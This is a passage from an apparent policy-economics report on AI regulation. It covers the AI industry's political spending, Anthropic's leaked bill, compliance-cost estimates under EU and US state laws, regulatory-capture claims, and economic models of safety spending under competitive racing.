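Companies and their owners spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Much of the election money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Some is what critics call dark money, which goes to non-profit groups that don't have to name their donors.

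| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | For safety rules |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | A super PAC | For safety rules |
| Technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million planned for 2026 | Leading the Future | For lighter regulation |
| Meta | About $65 million committed | Its own committees for state elections | For candidates friendly to the AI industry |

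Anthropic gave its first $20 million in February 2026, when Leading the Future was already planning to spend $125 million (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). It gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). Together, the two gifts are more than five times the total Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026. Amodei's $1 million was a personal donation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

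Anthropic's employees can also give through AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that can donate directly to candidates. Federal law caps each employee's contributions to it at $5,000 a year, and AnthroPAC plans to support both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Some employees also donated personally to Massachusetts state candidates and committees, giving more than $64,000 while the state's legislators were weighing AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). Personal donations aren't company spending, although candidates may notice where the donors work.

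Industry totals depend on which donors are counted and whether pledges are included. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million by late September. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs. Pledges can still change, so the lower figure is the safer estimate of money actually given. If that figure includes both of Anthropic's gifts, about 22 per cent of it came from a company that wants more safety regulation.

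Campaign Legal Center compares the strategy to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying for several years to prevent strict oversight. The strategy can work even if a super PAC doesn't win many races, because other candidates see what happened to the one it attacked.

The clearest test of political spending so far was a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, was the candidate most closely identified with frontier AI regulation and the first that Leading the Future publicly chose to oppose. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million on the race, including $3 million that Public First Action passed to a committee backing Bores. Leading the Future also spent heavily and ran attacks on Bores, who lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. This result alone can't show that the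 money decided the race.

METR estimates that a two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million, so Anthropic's $40 million would have paid for at most four. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter cost slightly more than the $1.5 million estimated earlier for testing one hypothetical model.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Spending totals don't show what a company asks for. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's public position with its draft text. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

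First, outside evaluators would not need a licence. Without licensing, a developer could hire a lenient evaluator, the problem that the Gujarat experiment found among pollution auditors. The counterargument is that few organisations can test frontier models, and a slow licensing process could leave the government with even fewer.

Second, the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard, since even METR's team inside Anthropic found much of its best evidence ambiguous. A danger that builds gradually might never count as imminent. The court would also have to act fast, because a company may release a model within days of the final test report. But an agency that could block models without going to court could also use that power against a company it disliked, and Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

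Third, the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said in response to criticism that this provision's wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Until it does, nobody can tell how much of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would survive. A narrow override might remove only duplicate paperwork, such as separate incident reports to California and New York, while a broad one could remove duties that Congress hadn't replaced.

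The draft fits a pattern that Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees in Anthropic's earlier choices. The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Lansing oversimplifies Anthropic's position on SB 1047, because after legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Still, Anthropic has repeatedly asked for more regulation than most of its competitors want but less than many safety advocates do.

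The lobbying disclosures would not have shown any of this. The closest entry in Anthropic's second-quarter report is "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could describe this bill or almost any other AI bill.

### A cost of regulation or an investment in shaping it

Some policy work, such as preparing New York's ownership statement, is a cost of regulation. But companies mostly spend money on lobbying and elections before a rule exists, hoping to influence it. American tax law makes a similar distinction, generally letting companies deduct the cost of complying with a law but not the cost of lobbying or supporting a candidate.

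Lobbying can pay off even if it rarely works. In the earlier example, delaying a model by a month cost the developer $200 million if the successor arrived on time. Suppose the developer expects Congress to pass a rule that would delay one model by a month. Spending $2 million on lobbying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that rule by more than one percentage point. A company can't measure such a small effect, so it may keep paying for lobbying that achieves nothing, or spend much less than would be profitable.

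This calculation explains donations to Leading the Future better than it explains Anthropic's $40 million, which supports candidates who want to regulate Anthropic. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) offers the cynical explanation that big business created these regulations, so nobody has to capture them. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Whether the rules shut out smaller rivals depends on what compliance costs them.

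There are at least two other explanations. Anthropic's leaders may believe what they say about the dangers, as Amodei's personal donation suggests, though $1 million is a small sum for the head of such a valuable company. Or Anthropic may prefer rules that it already follows, such as SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. All three motives would lead to the same donation, and a company can have all of them.

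Better evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere would be its support for a rule that would cost it a lot. The leaked bill isn't such a rule, because the provision that could have cost Anthropic most, the power to block a model, came with a standard that the government would rarely meet. But the bill doesn't show that the concern is a pretence, because it would have given the government a power that neither state law contains.

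Critics sometimes overstate how one-sided the spending is. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it may be, but a large sum, $40 million, is not.

### What the disclosures leave out

Salaries are probably the largest omission. OpenAI's global affairs department had 35 people in 2024 and expected to have 50 by the end of the year, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. At an assumed $300,000 each, 35 people would cost $10.5 million a year, about six times the $1.76 million that OpenAI reported for federal lobbying in 2024. But many of them presumably worked on other countries, communications or research, which the Act doesn't cover. A company also doesn't have to list an employee as a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for it, so a chief executive who flies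 to Washington for two days of meetings usually doesn't have to be listed.

Trade associations also make it harder to measure what each company spends on lobbying. Issue One found that two technology groups, TechNet and NetChoice, spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Their members pay for this through dues, but the associations' reports don't show each member's share. A company may also include part of its dues in its own lobbying total, so adding the associations' spending to the companies' can count the same money twice.

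Grants to think tanks and universities usually don't count as lobbying, even when the research supports a company's position and the company's lobbyists give that research to congressional staff. Generally, neither the company nor the recipient has to publish the amount. Some companies disclose more than the law requires. Nvidia, for example, promises to report on its political contributions every six months, though not on those its employees make as individuals.

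## Estimates of what the rules cost large and small developers

Anyone who claims that AI rules shut out small companies needs an estimate of what the rules cost. For most published estimates, analysts list the tasks a law creates, judge how long each one takes and multiply the hours by a wage. None of the estimates below comes from a frontier developer's accounts.

### The European Commission's 2021 study

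The most quoted figure, 17 per cent, comes from a study that the European Commission paid for while drafting the AI Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of five requirements planned for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They took their time estimates from tables that the German statistical office uses to measure administrative burdens, then checked them with companies and experts.

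For one average system, the tasks took about 343 hours, which comes to €10,977 at €32 an hour. Part-time extra staff, security testing and data added €18,300. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the €170,000 that the study assumed an average system costs to develop.

The 17 per cent figure assumes that a company does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues also estimated how much of that work companies would do without the law, and subtracting it lowered the average to €18,629, or 11 per cent, by 2025. They based this estimate on a ranking of industries by how heavily they use data, without measuring current practice, and assumed that the best-prepared industry, information technology, would avoid half the cost. For a software company, that assumption gives about 8.6 per cent.

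For certification, a company without a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it develops its products) would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The study excluded fees for outside lawyers and consultants because they vary too much between companies. Analysts working for the UK government later noted that it also excluded wider effects, such as higher consumer prices and market uncertainty.

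These percentages don't apply to frontier models, because many of the tasks in the study, such as explaining an accuracy score to lay readers, take about as long for an expensive system as for a cheap one. Applying the 17 per cent figure to a model that costs €1 billion to develop would give €170 million of compliance work, which overstates the cost.

### How €2.4 billion became €31 billion

In a July 2021 report for the Center for Data Innovation, Benjamin Mueller used the study to claim that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. He also put the cost to a small or medium-sized company at up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The center is a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose donors have included large technology companies.

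The €31 billion matches the sum of the study's highest yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025. Those figures apply only if every AI system is high-risk and no company already does any of the required work. Renda and colleagues expected only 10 per cent of systems to be high-risk, which reduces the total to €3.1 billion. Subtracting the cost of work companies would do anyway reduces it to €2.4 billion, excluding certification costs.

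*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the same researchers as the study, makes both objections. It also says Mueller probably reached €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost of a quality system to the cost of a year's maintenance. A company pays the set-up cost only once, and only if it has no such system.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller stood by including quality systems and replied that the debate depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk. This is fair, because the 10 per cent figure was an assumption. But the Center's report classed only about 35 per cent of the economy, by value, as high-risk sectors. Even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, and those systems made up 35 per cent of all AI systems, the total would be about €8.5 billion.

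Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would reduce an average small or medium-sized company's profit by 40 per cent. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent, so the company would lose €400,000 of its €1 million profit. The 40 per cent figure is right for the first year at the highest cost estimate. In later years, maintaining the system would take about 7 per cent of profit.

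People still cite the 17 per cent figure. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a paper on using language models to check legal compliance, gives it as the possible cost of compliance assessments alone. The paper cites Laurer and colleagues (2021), apparently the CEPS article written to stop people misusing the number.

The Commission has since proposed simpler documentation for small and mid-sized companies, which it expects to save at least €225 million a year, Eunews reported. That saving is for ordinary businesses that make or use AI systems, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the duties on frontier models, which weren't in the 2021 proposal.

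### The estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated the cost of rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, while EU negotiators were deciding how strict to make them. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under discussion. The non-profit argued for binding rules, so its motive was the opposite of the one behind Mueller's report.

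The analysis counted only work beyond the red-teaming that developers already did. For the smallest model in the table, it assumed five extra employees for three months: three operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two researchers on €424,906. Outside experts cost $3,000 a day. Larger models needed longer tests and were more likely to fail the outside evaluation and have to repeat it.

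| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs "negligible". The percentages are low partly because they compare compliance with the full purchase price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. If training costs €50 million, compliance costs 2 per cent of that, almost five times the published share.

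The estimate for outside evaluation looks too low today. It covers experts, support staff and a second attempt, but little computing, and METR reportedly used almost as much in API credits during six days at OpenAI. If outside evaluation of the largest model instead cost €10 million, 24 times the estimate, total compliance would cost about €11 million, or 0.55 per cent of The Future Society's investment figure. That share is still small, but only because the estimate leaves out safeguards and delayed releases, which can cost far more than testing.

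The final Act and its Code of Practice differ from the Parliament's draft, so the table is only a rough guide to what the current rules cost.

### What American officials counted

California's legislature mainly examined what SB 53 would cost the state. In CalMatters' record of the bill, an August 2025 analysis by the Assembly's appropriations committee lists about $2 million a year for eight staff at the Department of Justice, $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, and about $1,000 an hour to run a courtroom. The analysis gives no figure for developers' costs, although that version of the bill still required yearly audits.

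Unlike California, New York imposes a levy on large developers to fund its new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill doesn't set the amount. If the office cost $2 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $400,000 a year.

The closest official estimate for frontier developers comes from a federal rule proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) divided the hours by 15 and got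 333 per company. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours as if they were compliance officers, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. These figures are weak evidence because they are also guesses and the lowest is below the government's estimate.

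Rinehart concluded that official estimates are probably too low. They are also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018 and found large errors in both directions. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The disagreement hardly matters for a large developer. At $150 an hour, 333 hours cost about $50,000 and 1,140 hours cost $171,000. Even $815,500 is only 0.16 per cent of $500 million in revenue.

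The cost per company matters much more when a rule covers many small companies. Economists commissioned by California to study its new privacy rules estimated that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law had to do one, the total would be $354 million. Rinehart points out that a small company may have to hire a consultant at about $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760.

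### Overlapping rules and automation

Companies that operate under several laws also duplicate compliance work. *SCITUS* (2026) used data from 15 Canadian organisations, ten of them public bodies, that had to satisfy several jurisdictions' AI rules. Complying separately with each set of rules took 192 to 256 hours per system, and 60 to 70 per cent of the resulting documents' content overlapped. Organisations that needed outside experts paid another $45,000 to $75,000 per system. The paper proposes a single framework to replace the separate assessments, so its authors had a reason to show that the existing method was wasteful. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share much of their wording, so one company's documents for the two states should overlap even more.

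AI may make compliance cheaper. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects future systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. It suggests lawmakers could delay a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work, which would help start-ups most. For frontier developers, though, someone would have to check an AI's report on its own maker's models, which could be the expensive part.

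### Who would pay a fixed cost

The strongest reason to think that safety rules favour large companies is that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Compliance work costing $10 million a year, several times The Future Society's estimate for the largest model it considered, would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion, 2 per cent at one with $500 million, and half at one with $20 million.

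But it assumes that all three companies have the same duties. Under the thresholds in the three main laws, they don't.

| Company | $10 million as a share of revenue | California and New York | EU rules for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion revenue, model above 10²⁶ operations | 0.02% | All duties | All duties |
| Just over $500 million revenue, model above 10²⁶ | 2% | All duties | All duties |
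| $20 million revenue, model above 10²⁶ | 50% | Short transparency report, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk | All duties |
| $20 million revenue, model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | 50% | None | All duties |
| $20 million revenue, product built on another company's model | 50% | None | Usually none |

In California and New York, the small company that would spend half its revenue on full compliance doesn't have to do most of that work. If it trained a very large model, its remaining duties might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If it only builds products on other developers' models, New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply to it, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Few companies of any size were near the compute threshold when California passed its law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside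 analysts who thought that only a few models exceeded it.

Start-ups that adapt downloadable models may be covered by both state laws without realizing it, because the laws count the computing used for the original training run as well as for later fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's 10²⁶-operation model could arguably count as having trained a frontier model, even if it added very little computing itself. It would face only the lighter duties.

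The EU's rules could hurt a small developer more, because the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk doesn't depend on revenue. Under the Act, small companies should have simpler ways to comply, but they aren't exempt. Still, training a model that meets the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a developer with little revenue must have rich investors. If a start-up has raised $1 billion and spends 1 per cent of it, or $10 million, on compliance each year, that is a real cost but is unlikely to decide whether the company survives.

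Companies with revenue just above $500 million are the most exposed. They have all the duties of the largest companies, and compliance takes up a hundred times as large a share of their revenue as it does at a company with $50 billion.

### Do large developers want rules to hurt their rivals?

David Sacks, an investor who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups through state laws. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes similar criticism of the two companies' proposals in September 2026 and cites Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere. Defenders of open-weight models suspect the leading companies of wanting to restrict a cheaper competitor.

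The accusation combines four claims:

1. The rules impose costs that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals.
2. Those rivals actually have to comply.
3. Large developers gain more from their rivals' losses than they pay to comply.
4. Large developers support the rules for that reason.

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but preparation also matters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest ones that mirror what the industry already does. The added cost is therefore highest for a developer that doesn't already follow those practices, which could be another large company. If Anthropic hoped to burden a competitor with SB 53, Meta or xAI would be a more likely target than a start-up.

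Whether rivals have to comply depends on the rule. Sacks's complaint about start-ups is weak against SB 53, which exempts nearly all of them from the expensive duties. Cohere would avoid those duties in California and New York as long as its group's yearly revenue did not exceed $500 million, whatever the size of its models. The complaint is much stronger against broad state rules such as California's privacy assessments, which could cover tens of thousands of businesses.

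Open-weight developers can't comply with some proposed rules, a problem that a revenue threshold can't solve. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that many proposals assume one company builds a product and controls how people use it. After releasing its weights, a developer can't monitor every user or withdraw the model, so a law requiring it to do so would amount to a ban, even if the paperwork cost nothing. Slater reports that open-source developers persuaded California legislators to fix several such mismatches without giving up the bills' safety goals. But they needed legal and technical experts, which a volunteer project is less likely to have than a company with its own lobbyists.

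A large developer would need only a small gain in sales to recover what the rules cost it. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a 50 per cent margin on extra sales would recover $10 million if rivals' troubles brought it $20 million in business, or 0.04 per cent of its revenue. The third claim is therefore plausible wherever a rule weakens competitors. It is less plausible for the current state laws, because only large developers pay New York's levy and only they face civil fines in either state. The main foreign competitors, such as China's Moonshot, may also be hard for a state attorney general to pursue. Those laws could therefore cost Anthropic money without slowing the rivals it worries about most.

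Large developers disagree about regulation, which weakens the claim about motive. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and is spending heavily to elect candidates friendly to the industry. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google added their names within days, according to Mike Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt. Anthropic, the remaining holdout of the three, has never released an open-weight model. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the odd one out in nearly every dispute over AI policy. If regulation plainly benefited all the leading developers, more of them should side with Anthropic.

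In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheap Chinese open-weight models are taking business from them. This is a real conflict of interest, and legislators should discount what the companies say about their rivals' models. But the timing proves little about whether the warnings are sincere, because Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

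Some critics use "capture" more narrowly, to mean that companies take control of the officials who regulate them. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines ("trunk carriers") in 40 years. Airlines needed the Board's permission to fly routes between states, but neither California nor New York can refuse a start-up permission to release a model. The comparison better fits the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Under such a law, the main risk to a small company would be that the regulator accepted only the kind of evidence large companies can afford to produce.

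The evidence so far supports only a limited version of the accusation that large developers back regulation to harm small rivals. Large developers can gain from rules that apply to everyone, and they have a financial reason to oppose open-weight models. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are poorly suited to harming small rivals, so supporting them is weak evidence of that motive.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

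The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, is the best-studied technology rule that affected competition. It limits how organisations collect and use personal data, and its main duties apply to small companies as well as large ones.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. Most of the overall change had disappeared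 by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, where regulators were most active.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites an estimate that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. It also cites a finding that companies stored 26 per cent less data but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The storage and cost results are consistent because data is a small part of most companies' costs. If data makes up 2 per cent of costs and becomes 20 per cent more expensive, total costs rise by 0.4 per cent. According to the review, the most robust finding is that small firms bore the cost and the resulting concentration helped large ones.

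The effect on new products may have been larger. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been worthless or careless with people's data, so the loss to consumers is uncertain.

The comparison with AI works best for rules that apply to companies of any size. Like the GDPR, the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems can apply to a ten-person company, such as one that sells recruitment software. The EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models also apply regardless of revenue, but they affect only companies that can afford very large training runs.

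SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ from the GDPR in two ways. First, they reserve most duties for large companies. The review recommends this approach and praises India's data protection law for placing the heaviest duties on the largest data users. Second, the two AI laws mostly require companies to describe and report what they do, whereas the GDPR restricted personal data, which many small advertising companies needed for their basic product. An AI law that restricted fine-tuning or the release of weights would be more like the GDPR, because small developers depend on both.

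Under the GDPR, websites dropped small suppliers even though the law didn't require it, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed less likely to get them into trouble. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way. If so, a small developer's legal exemption would do little to help it win the contract.

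## Economic models of safety spending under competition

Company accounts don't show how much safety a company gave up because a rival was close behind, so economists study the question with models. They assume what each company wants and knows, then calculate what it would do. The numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions, but a model can show which assumption an argument depends on.

### The race to be first

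Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
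- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

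*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two companies, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each company's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time without risk, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But either company could then raise its chance of winning to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.9 while the other made no cut. Once both are at 0.5, neither gains from cutting further.

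The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, all with *μ* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two companies, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four companies, *e* = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

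More information about capabilities also raises the risk compared with having none. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of competition between states, finds that information about rivals can also lower the risk, because states may learn that they are far apart in capability and compete less.

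Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a stronger reason for openness about capabilities. In their model, two profit-maximising companies can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. When that risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, they hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

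The two models give different results because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team can't respond if a rival speeds up. AI companies can respond, so the newer model is the better guide to whether reports such as METR's on the companies' internal AI models encourage racing. The newer model still assumes that safety research advances at the same rate no matter how much the companies spend.

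### Who should give up computing power for safety

The race model doesn't specify what a company gives up to be safer. For a frontier developer, much of what it gives up is computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats computing power as divided among capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and serving customers, so more for one use leaves less for the others.

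Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. The safety share is an assumption, but Gan also cites a rare figure from a developer. Using best-effort labels, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026.

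A regulator wants to minimise the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. It accepts two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the service they would otherwise have received during the period. No stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up.

Extra safety compute can come from the compute used to serve customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also leaves people exposed to each level for longer. The table compares the two sources when safety already gets about 15 per cent of compute, with the figures for taking it from customers set to 1.

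| For each extra unit of safety compute | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 1 | 1.25 |
| Service lost, if research computers can serve customers once research ends | 1 | 1.68 |
| Service lost, if they can't | 1 | 0.94 |

Capability research is the better source of compute when the research lost is worth less than 1.25 times as much service. Its worth depends on the value of finishing sooner. Capability research is no longer needed once the final stage arrives. If its computers can switch to serving customers at once, each month of delay postpones a large improvement in service, so the compute should come from customers. If they can't switch, customers lose little from delay, and some of the compute should come from research too.

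The answer also changes if research starts with a larger share of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Above about 64 per cent, research is the cheaper source even if all its computers could switch. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

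In the main case, raising safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8 per cent, taken from customers' share, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Using more of the safety compute early cuts it to 51 per cent, because early discoveries protect against everything that follows. If the probability at full speed is 25 per cent, the same approach cuts it to 14 per cent.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent, which assumes that safety research works well. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the period. In a variant where the danger continues, one of the rules Gan tested leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 per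 cent. The comparison between funding sources is more robust, since it gives the same result at 75 and 25 per cent.

### What changes when rivals respond

That model has only one developer. A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all. Each developer accepts another month's delay only if that month removes 33 times as much risk as would justify the delay for the three together. This is partly because each counts only its own share of the loss, but mostly because it fears losing the prize.

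In the model, developers that race finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, set to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. If only one developer slowed to that pace, its rivals would also slow somewhat, but the chance would fall only to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule.

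Requiring more safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race. If all three companies must raise their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, taking the compute from customers. The risk still falls, to 54 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord could reduce risk through its audits but would not slow the race.

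The strength of the race is partly an assumption, because Gan adjusted the value of arriving early until developers in the model chose to spend half their compute on research. The multiple of 33 falls to about 7 if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent.

### When safety pays for itself

In the race models, a company that spends more on safety falls behind. But unsafe products can lose sales and attract lawsuits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a developer that sells competing businesses access to its AI model, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency suffers, so agencies will pay more for a safer model. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody can sue it.

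A simpler version with one company shows how much it would spend. Let *x* be its yearly safety spending and *N* the number of accidents it expects, which falls as *x* rises. Each accident costs it *S* in lost sales, *D* in damages and *F* in fines. The company wants to minimise

*x* + *N* × (*S* + *D* + *F*).

It should keep spending as long as another dollar saves more than a dollar, and stop when

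(accidents prevented by the last dollar) × (*S* + *D* + *F*) = $1.

Suppose that *N* = 10/*x*, with *x* in millions of dollars, and that each accident costs the company $40 million in total, made up of $24 million in lost sales, $15 million in damages and $1 million in fines. The company does best to spend $20 million and expect one accident every two years. The twentieth million reduces expected accident costs by $1.05 million, while a twenty-first would reduce them by only $0.95 million.

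The company would spend that money without a regulator requiring it. A legal minimum of $15 million would change nothing, and Tsoy likewise finds that a safety floor below the level companies already choose has no effect. Small fines also have little effect. Without the $1 million fine, the company would still spend about $19.7 million on safety, only about $250,000 less.

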